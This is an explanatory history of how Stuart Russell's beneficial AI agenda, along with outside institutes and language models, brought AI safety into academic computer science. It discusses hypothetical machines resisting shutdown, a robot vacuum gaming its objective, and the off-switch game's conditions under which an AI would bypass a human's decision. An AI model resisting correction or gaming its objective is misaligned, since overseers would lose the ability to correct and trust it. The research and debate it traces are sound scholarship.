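# How Stuart Russell's beneficial AI agenda brought safety research into academic computer science

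## Background: Russell, his agenda, and AI safety before 2014

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2014 he has argued that the usual way of designing AI systems becomes more dangerous as the systems become more capable, and he has proposed an alternative. He has also tried to persuade computer scientists to treat AI safety as an ordinary research subject.

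AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems that malfunction, that people misuse, or that escape human control. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people want. AI ethics has a largely separate history and deals with harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

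In 2009 a panel of prominent AI researchers advised their colleagues to explain to the public that machines were unlikely to escape human control. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, had convened the panel. In January 2025 AAAI gave Russell a prize, and its awards committee credited him with "leadership in creating the field of AI safety" (*2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner*, 2025). Committees write such citations to praise the winner, so this one is weak evidence of how much he did to create the field.

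There are three competing explanations for what happened in between. The first is that Russell's agenda made the subject respectable. The second is that powerful language models (systems that learn to predict text and can then converse, write and program) forced people who had ignored Russell to take the subject seriously. The third is that the credit belongs to a community outside the universities, which had worried about AI for years and whose donors paid people to study it. All three can be partly true, so the dispute is mostly about how much each contributed.

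### Russell's standing

Russell studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford before joining Berkeley in 1986. His textbook with Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was first published in the mid-1990s. According to the Royal Society's profile *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. Many of the researchers he later had to persuade had learned or taught AI from the book.

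Russell's technical work spans much of the field, including bounded rationality (how an agent should decide when it lacks the time or computing power to find the best choice), ways of combining logic with probability, and a monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. His work on inverse reinforcement learning matters most to his safety agenda. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns it. In the inverse version, the machine watches someone act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Russell was publishing on this by 1998, long before he tied it to safety.

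Russell also earned most of his standing before the agenda. The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave him its Computers and Thought Award, for researchers under 35, in 1995. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had both made him a fellow by 2003, and he held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. He later gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, shared the 2022 ACM-AAAI Allen Newell Award with the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf (Rossi, 2023), and was elected to the Royal Society in 2025.

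Even some of Russell's later honours had little to do with safety. When IJCAI (2022) gave him its Award for Research Excellence, the citation covered his work on logic and probability, bounded rationality and learning under uncertainty. He then used his prize lecture to argue for "a revision in the standard model of AI". The credibility argument would have to work roughly like this, with the authority he earned on one subject leading colleagues to listen to him on another. The honours are evidence that colleagues had reason to listen, but not that anyone changed their research as a result.

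### The agenda and the model it rejects

Russell calls the usual way of designing AI the standard model. People fix an objective in advance, and the machine optimises it. A route-finder minimises the cost of a journey, and a reinforcement learner maximises its reward. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the idea to a long tradition in philosophy and economics in which acting rationally means choosing the actions that best serve one's objectives. He notes that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way.

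His objection is that people cannot write down everything they care about. An incomplete objective does little damage in a laboratory or on a chessboard, but in the open world a capable machine will pursue the objective as written and will have reason to stop anyone who interferes. Russell (2019), in a set of lecture slides titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, made the point with a joke about a household robot: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Nobody has to program a survival instinct into the robot, because the goal of fetching coffee already gives it a reason to keep itself running.

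Russell's alternative, the beneficial AI agenda, is to build machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. A machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has reason to ask people what they want, accept correction and let people switch it off, because a person's objection is evidence that it has misjudged their preferences.

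The machine's uncertainty about human preferences matters only because further evidence can reduce it. If no more evidence could arrive, the machine could average over the possible preferences and optimise the average, which would be the standard model again. When evidence arrives while the machine is acting, it does better to wait, watch and defer. Russell and his colleagues formalised this as the assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose goals only the person knows. AAAI's committee described machines that solve such games as "provably beneficial to humans". The proofs hold under assumptions about the machine's starting beliefs, and much of the later argument is about whether real systems can meet those assumptions.

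The agenda is easy to confuse with alignment in the everyday sense. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) relayed an interview in which Russell recalled that he first used "alignment" of goals in 2014 and said that he regrets it. People took the word to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he thinks nobody can achieve. The date comes from his memory, but it matches the usual starting point given for the agenda.

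Russell's diagnosis also fits some AI systems better than others. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said at a conference in India that researchers had pursued rational behaviour from the late 1950s until about 2020 and then "started just imitating human beings". If so, he aimed his critique at a kind of AI that was about to become less central, and the later acceptance of safety may owe less to the critique than its success suggests.

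### How computer science accepts a subject

Most sciences publish finished work in journals, but computer scientists publish mainly at annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML for machine learning and AAAI and IJCAI for AI as a whole. Researchers submit full papers to a conference's main track, where several anonymous reviewers judge each one and the organisers reject most of them. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings. A handful of enthusiasts can propose a workshop, choose the speakers and review short papers lightly. A workshop therefore shows that some people care about a subject, while a steady flow of main-track papers shows that reviewers with no stake in it think the work is sound.

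Academic careers depend on published papers. A doctoral student needs a professor willing to supervise the topic for about five years, and then publications that a hiring committee in another department will respect. New professors must win grants, usually from public agencies whose panels consist of other computer scientists. A subject enters textbooks late, when authors think every student should learn about it. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, make a similar point about how textbooks, advisors and journals shape what a research community considers part of its work.

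A subject has academic acceptance when people can teach it, publish on it in main tracks, and win jobs and grants with it without first having to argue that it belongs in computer science. These signs of acceptance don't all arrive together. As late as 2021, Dean and colleagues still called AI safety "nascent", with regular workshops at the large meetings but no independent conference. Fairness in machine learning, a branch of AI ethics, had moved faster, growing from a workshop at ICML into an ACM conference that Dean and colleagues date to 2017.

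A donor can pay for a workshop, a research centre or a student's stipend, but it is far harder for a donor to influence anonymous reviewers or a department choosing among forty plausible applicants for one post. Reviewing and hiring decisions therefore deserve more weight as evidence of academic acceptance than a list of new centres.

### Warnings from outside the field

People have worried about losing control of intelligent machines since the early days of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing, who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, told an audience in Manchester that once machines could think, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to Russell's argument in 1960. He wrote that we should make sure that "the purpose put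 into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell put this line on his slides.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the idea under the name "singularity".

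None of this became a research programme in computer science. Russell remarks that AI researchers write mostly about how to achieve success and seldom about what would follow from it. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster, he recalled no computer science textbook with a chapter on ethics, and no lecturer who raised ethics in any course during his doctorate. He thought the field was young and focused on making useful things, and that its members assumed nothing on a screen could hurt anyone. He said he had also missed the flaw in the standard model when he wrote the first edition of his own textbook, even though the book contained an example of it, an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. Russell may misremember, and he has a reason to tell his career as a conversion, but he was also admitting a mistake in his own book.

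People outside the field took up the question instead. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. He believed that designers had to give a machine the right goals before it could improve itself, because they might be unable to correct them afterwards. The institute relied on donations and published much of its work itself. A large online community later formed around Yudkowsky's ideas.

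Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the worry a more academic form. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But his university post and scholarly publications were in philosophy. A doctoral student in machine learning who had read all of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2012 could still have had trouble finding a supervisor for the subject.

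### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures provides the best record of how senior AI researchers viewed such warnings. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened it as president of AAAI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. Russell was not a member, though Selman and another member, Michael Wellman, later joined the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. The panel's terms of reference mentioned Good and Vinge and committed it to responding to concerns about loss of human control.

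After months of discussion by email and telephone, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The programme in IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) listed an hour-long session that July for them to present highlights. The chairs issued an interim report in August.

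Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that had studied these fears associated them with novels, films and futurists. It recommended outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and returning attention to practical, shorter-term problems. The chairs considered the parallel with the biologists' 1975 meeting only symbolic, because the biologists had faced fast and alarming developments and had recently observed a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists found somewhat disappointing.

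Despite its scepticism, the same group thought more research worthwhile on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion". A second group recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on smooth handovers between automation and human control. It also foresaw malicious software that learns about its victims, though the chairs knew of no case yet. A third group considered legal liability, decisions about medical treatment and weapons, and machines that simulate feelings. Much of this would now count as AI safety or AI ethics, but the panel rejected the particular fear that Russell later took up.

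The AAAI panel's judgement is better evidence of what leading AI researchers thought than of how risky AI was. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, reported no vote or probabilities. They wanted scientists to share the reasons for their "overall comfort" but did not give those reasons in the report. AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report and some slides, but no fuller report. A collection of essays on the singularity reprinted the text as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

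Selman later recalled in a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that members saw "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings came from outside AI and struck them as too alarmist. Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

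Selman's account complicates a simple story with Russell at its centre. Selman became Russell's colleague at CHAI and had no obvious motive to play him down, yet he attributed the first shift in opinion to technical progress, years before the powerful language models. His evidence is only one insider's impression on a few slides. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also named the panel as the root of that long-running study of AI's effects on society. Part of the AI establishment was therefore already moving towards the subject without Russell's help, though slowly and with other priorities.

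### Three tests of causation

Whether Russell's agenda caused the acceptance of AI safety depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can rerun the history of computer science without Russell, without language models, or without the donors, but three tests can still strengthen or weaken each explanation.

Russell's agenda dates from about 2014, so it cannot explain why the AAAI panel called for research on verifying system behaviour in 2009. Timing is of little help in choosing between possible causes that coincided, as several did in 2014. That year, Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, Russell began to write publicly about the danger, and researchers were still absorbing the advances in perception that had impressed Selman.

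Another test is whether anyone can trace Russell's influence through specific cases, such as a student he supervised whom another university then hired, a main-track paper that builds on the assistance game, or a grant that paid for a post. Such cases show that he had some influence, but not how much. Students who already cared about safety may have gone to Berkeley for that reason, and might have worked on it elsewhere.

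The last test is whether safety research took hold where a proposed cause was absent. If it took hold just as firmly among professors with no tie to Russell, in years before capable language models, or in departments that outside donors never funded, then the missing factor was not necessary. Clean comparisons are scarce because so many AI departments teach from Russell's book that hardly any are wholly free of his influence.

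Fairness research offers a rough comparison. According to Dean and colleagues, it was prompted by a press investigation into racial inequalities in the software that courts used for pretrial detention, and by legal arguments about discrimination. Computer scientists gave the subject its own conference without the beneficial AI agenda or a powerful language model. But biased software was already affecting defendants, while the loss of control that worried Russell was still a forecast, so his concern may have needed a more eminent advocate.

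## The view that Russell's agenda made safety respectable

People who credit Russell with making AI safety acceptable usually argue that AI researchers could not dismiss him as they had dismissed Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because he was an insider. They also argue that he turned a philosophical worry into technical problems that a conference reviewer could assess without having an opinion about superintelligence.

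The boldest version of the insider claim is in Slate Star Codex's 2020 review of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers. The reviewer called the book "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served as that proof since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher, and the reviewer thought a book by an expert in the relevant field was better proof. The reviewer also credited Russell with making the danger sound normal. Bostrom had worked through outlandish scenarios, including a machine that puts all of humanity into cryostasis, whereas Russell began with social media, biased algorithms and self-driving cars. He traced their faults to machines that optimise one easily described quantity, then argued that far more capable machines would have the same fault.

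Slate Star Codex was popular in the online community around Yudkowsky, so this praise came from someone writing largely for people who already feared the danger. It is good evidence that those readers valued Russell's endorsement, but weak evidence that his colleagues in computer science did. The work Russell and his allies wrote between 2014 and 2019, and where they managed to publish it, is better evidence of his colleagues' views.

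### The essays of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the *Independent*, a British newspaper, printed *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They compared the experts' attitude towards AI with telling aliens who will land in a few decades that we'll leave the lights on for them. They complained that little serious research on the subject went on outside non-profit institutes, and named four, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

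Russell already had ties to these groups. Five days later, Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Russell sat on the advisory board of another of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Although he was an insider in computer science, he had allies outside the field before most of his colleagues heard the argument from him.

Russell made the argument at more length that November in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), part of a discussion on Edge, a website where scientists debate one another. Most of the other contributors thought the fears were exaggerated. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

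Russell told his colleagues that they were rebutting the wrong argument. The serious concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of an objective that leaves something out, not machines that wake up and turn evil. He explained this in terms that engineers would recognise. When a system optimises a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a machine's objective is only to maximise a factory's output, nothing in that objective limits the smoke, and people who care about the smoke may hate the optimal solution.

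Russell proposed changing the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He compared this to fusion research, in which containing the reaction is part of the subject. He also wrote that regulating basic research seemed infeasible and misdirected. A colleague could therefore agree with him and keep building AI, which Yudkowsky's warnings had made harder to imagine.

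Institutes outside the field welcomed the essay. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) highlighted his appeal to researchers to rethink their goals, and FHI quoted the essay on its website as a description of its own position. Russell himself had credited the substantial arguments to Bostrom and to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about machines' reasons for self-preservation in 2008. Since Russell didn't discover the problem, the case for him has to be that the same argument spread further when the textbook's author made it.

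### The open letter and the research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. CRASSH, a humanities centre at Cambridge, reported that CSER helped organise the meeting and that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it. The institute announced an open letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015).

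The signatories called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely" and said it could start at once. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed some of the first 70 or so, including Russell, his co-author Norvig, the AAAI president Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, the three founders of Google DeepMind, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. AAAI then printed the letter in its magazine as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*, with Horvitz and Selman among the named authors. An editor's note to the printed version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), put the signatures at nearly 7,000, many of them from AAAI fellows. The count on the letter's web page, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, later passed 8,000.

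Six years earlier, Horvitz and Selman had reported their panel's "overall skepticism" about losing control of intelligent machines. Now they had signed the same letter as Yudkowsky. But signing it didn't require them to retract anything, because the letter left out superintelligence, which was discussed in a longer accompanying document.

That document was Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which AAAI's magazine published in 2015. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, so two of the three authors came from the outside institutes. They presented their agenda as a natural continuation of the 2009 panel and quoted both its scepticism and its call for more research.

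The restatement is clearest in how Russell and colleagues sorted the problems. They took four kinds of failure that software engineers would recognise and used them as headings for both near-term systems and machines that might surpass people.

| Heading | Question | Near-term case | Long-term case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did we build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car obeys formal constraints | Proving things about a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
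| Validity | Did we build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that games its objective | Machines that learn human values by observing behaviour |
| Security | Can someone manipulate it? | Attacks on AI systems, and attacks that use AI | "Containers" for systems that might misbehave |
| Control | If we built it wrong, can we fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | Machines that do not resist shutdown |

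Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It will dump the dirt and clean it up again forever. The designer should have asked for a clean floor instead. Russell and colleagues explained that a proof about such a machine has the form "if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements". Even if the proof is flawless, the result can be bad because the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements were wrong.

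To justify the long-term half, they argued that the probability of building machines better than people at most cognitive tasks need only be "non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A sceptic could accept this without agreeing that the danger is likely. The argument justifies only a modest investment, which is all they asked for. They also "vigorously" contested critics' description of the agenda as "anti-AI".

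### The assistance game and the founding of CHAI

In June 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues formalized one line of that agenda mathematically. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine both receive the person's reward.

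Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person and a robot working together can do better than this. A cook with a robot helper, for example, might first pick up the ingredient that gives away the recipe, even if she would normally start with another. The researchers also showed that finding the best joint strategy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing everything relevant. AI researchers had studied such models for decades, so a reviewer could check the proofs with familiar tools. The paper appeared at NeurIPS that year.

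The solutions were hard to compute, though. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a faster method and tested it on a simulated cooking task, in which a person who signals her intentions gets more out of the robot than one who acts as if alone. The method could solve "larger, non-trivial" games but, by the paper's own account, was still far from aligning values in the real world.

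CHAI opened soon after the first paper, and its launch notice, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), on the Future of Life Institute's website, described the centre's purpose as training systems to understand what people really want, rather than relying only on their initial programming. The founding faculty were Russell, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Most of them had made their names in areas of AI other than safety. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the centre held its first annual workshop in May 2017, with the stated aim of helping to "reorient the field" towards provably beneficial systems.

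Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had made risks from advanced AI a priority that year, paid for the launch with a grant of about $5.6 million. The reasons it published in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* amount to a bet on the insider argument. The staff expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build careers on it, and to let those already interested spend more time on it. They hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. Their study of other fields suggested that successful philanthropists often founded academic centres. They also thought Russell was a good communicator with a good reputation, and more focused on the risks that worried them than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic" they knew of.

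Berkeley staff reviewed that page before Open Philanthropy published it, so it probably wouldn't contain frank doubts about Russell. Open Philanthropy still gave only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It also understood that Russell would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money. Russell's standing attracted the grant, but the centre might not have existed in 2016 without it.

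### The off-switch game

That November, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the assistance game to the best-known fear about intelligent machines, that they would stop people from turning them off. The paper is the clearest example of what Russell's side means by restating a philosophical worry.

Suppose that a machine can take an action worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine has three choices:

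- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it announces its plan and lets the person decide, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision carries information that it lacks.

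Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, if the machine thinks the action could be good or bad and the person always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is strictly better than acting at once or switching off. The margin is the smaller of the expected harm from acting at once (here 0.4 × 10 = 4) and the expected benefit lost by switching off (0.6 × 10 = 6). Economists call this principle the value of information, meaning that free and relevant evidence never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

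The proof depends on the person judging correctly. If she is right only with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × *p* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × 10, or 10*p* − 4. This is more than 2, the value of bypassing her, only when *p* is above 0.6. If she decides by tossing a coin, letting her decide is worth 1, so the machine does better to bypass her. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should defer only to someone who is right more often than the machine is confident. A machine that is 99% sure its plan is good would need a person who is right more than 99% of the time.

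Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also proved that a machine with no uncertainty will defer only to a perfectly rational person. For a machine whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, they showed that the incentive to defer grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices track what is good for her. The incentive shrinks as the machine's best guess more strongly favors one option and as the person overrules it more often.

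Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is useless to them. In the simulations, usefulness fell more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that the switch was the only source of information in their game. If the machine could learn about the person's wishes another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

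The theorem identifies conditions that matter to whether an uncertain machine is safe, but doesn't show that such machines are safe. Other researchers could then argue about those conditions in the same terms. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) soon solved the game for any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error. It found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics, and criticised the original assumptions about belief and error as typically unrealistic. This kind of exchange is routine in computer science, but Bostrom's thought experiments had produced little of it.

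Publication venues offer a rough test of how much Russell's restatement of the problem and his seniority each contributed. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors presented a formal treatment of the shutdown problem at an AAAI workshop. Their best result was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. Russell's group published its answer in the main proceedings of IJCAI in 2017. The difference in venue fits the view that Russell made safety respectable. But one of Yudkowsky's co-authors, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, also published a paper on interrupting learning machines in the 2016 proceedings of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established conference. He wrote it with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, without Russell. On this small sample, reviewers were willing to accept the subject from anyone who gave them a sound theorem about it.

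### *Human Compatible*

Russell set out the agenda for the general public in *Human Compatible*, which Viking published in October 2019. In one chapter he challenged leading researchers' reasons for not worrying, some of them under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, had compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this has done them little good.

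Russell also admits a problem with the technical programme in the book. In Slate Star Codex's retelling of his example, a robot learns that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's starting beliefs rule that out, it will never learn the truth, however much evidence it sees. If they allow for every conceivable pattern, it will never learn anything general about her. Russell wrote that there was "no working example" of a machine that solves this problem. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, he had listed further difficulties, including that people are irrational and weak-willed and that values differ between cultures. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he denied wanting to install any single set of values in a machine, an idea he has called the most common misunderstanding of his proposal.

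Some specialists remained unpersuaded. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, argued in the *New York Times* that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense not to pursue a goal in such a disastrous way. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar complaint in *Nature*. Both took Russell seriously enough to give a reasoned reply, which his admirers see as a sign that his agenda had made safety respectable.

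### A hearing without a change of research

The 2015 letter may have won Russell a polite hearing without changing what anyone else worked on, because signing it took little effort. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) celebrated two of its professors who had signed. The computer scientist Daniel Weld had argued with Oren Etzioni in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible way of making them safe. The law professor Ryan Calo had already proposed a Federal Robotics Commission. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited both men's earlier work. Weld's and Calo's signatures show that the letter brought together existing interests, and both men would probably have continued the same research without it.

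Russell gave the letter much of its scientific authority, but other people organised and paid for the meeting that produced it. Scientific American traced the warnings that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates gave at the time to Tegmark's initiative.

Russell's senior colleagues were still dismissing the fear of losing control of AI after 8,000 people had signed the 2015 open letter. Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study had listed loss of control among its topics in 2014. Yet the study's panel wrote in its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably not "even possible". Russell thought this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly taken that view, and he put it down to tribalism. If he was right, the publicity of 2014 and 2015 may have made some researchers more dismissive.

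David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a similar account of the years that followed, recalling in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. These are two people's impressions, but neither had an obvious reason to understate how welcoming computer science was. If Russell's standing had been enough to make the subject respectable, most of the suspicion should have gone by 2019.

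Russell's defenders can answer that some people did change their work. Dragan co-wrote the papers on the assistance game and the off switch as an assistant professor, a stage when an academic's career depends on what she chooses to publish. Half a dozen established professors put their names to CHAI. The ideas also spread beyond Berkeley, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that many of its research directions can be read as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015.

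But most of these people were already close to Russell or to the safety community. The 2017 reply to the off-switch paper grew out of a workshop in a series linked to Yudkowsky's institute, and ARCHES was written for people who already accept that AI might endanger humanity's survival. Dragan studied robots that work with people, so the assistance game suited her research well whether or not she feared superintelligence. Russell gave these researchers better problems and gave reviewers a reason to take those problems seriously. There is much less evidence from these years that researchers without such ties switched to safety work because he had asked them to.

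## The view that language models forced the subject on computer science

By 2019 Russell had gotten computer scientists to consider AI safety but had persuaded few of them. People who give the credit to language models argue that this was because the danger he described came from machines nobody had built, which left most computer scientists with nothing to examine. Once anyone with a browser could talk to a capable machine, they could also see it invent facts, contradict itself or explain something its makers had tried to stop it explaining. Researchers could find these failures worth studying without having an opinion on superintelligence. They could measure how often a system failed, change something and measure again, as they would in other engineering work.

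The view also explains why researchers were indifferent earlier. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and one of the two most cited computer scientists, described his own indifference in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* in August 2023. He had thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He and his colleagues therefore imagined that it would be quite different from the systems they were building, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Those systems were also too incompetent to feel threatening. Russell could dispute this reasoning, but a much more capable machine was more likely to change their minds.

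### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two months it had 100 million users, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023). OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A week later the Future of Life Institute, which had announced the 2015 open letter, published another letter asking laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) put the early signatories at more than 1,000, and the total later passed 30,000. Russell and Bengio signed, but no laboratory paused its training in response.

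In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, announced that he had left Google. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun of Meta had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind the language models. Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Jeff Clune, an AI professor who advises Google DeepMind, told Toronto Life that the warning was a "thunderclap", because people in this debate rarely change sides. Russell had by then been giving much the same warning for nine years, so he couldn't have had that effect.

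On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, who included over 100 professors of AI. Far more people, 8,000 in all, eventually signed the 2015 letter, but it asked signatories only to agree that research on safety was worthwhile.

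The list also shows that other prominent computer scientists now shared Russell's concern about extinction from AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named signatories who had written or co-written the standard textbooks on AI (Russell and Norvig), deep learning (Bengio and Ian Goodfellow) and reinforcement learning (Andrew Barto). Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, signed too. But the statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so a signatory could have been thinking mainly of terrorists with an AI-designed virus.

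According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people still found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which counts against the view that Russell had already made the subject respectable. The signatures were meant to create "common knowledge", so that worried experts would learn how many others were worried and know that everyone else had learned it too. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Toronto Life that people would have thought you "insane" for raising the subject in 2022. He was probably exaggerating, but he was also playing down the results of his own campaign.

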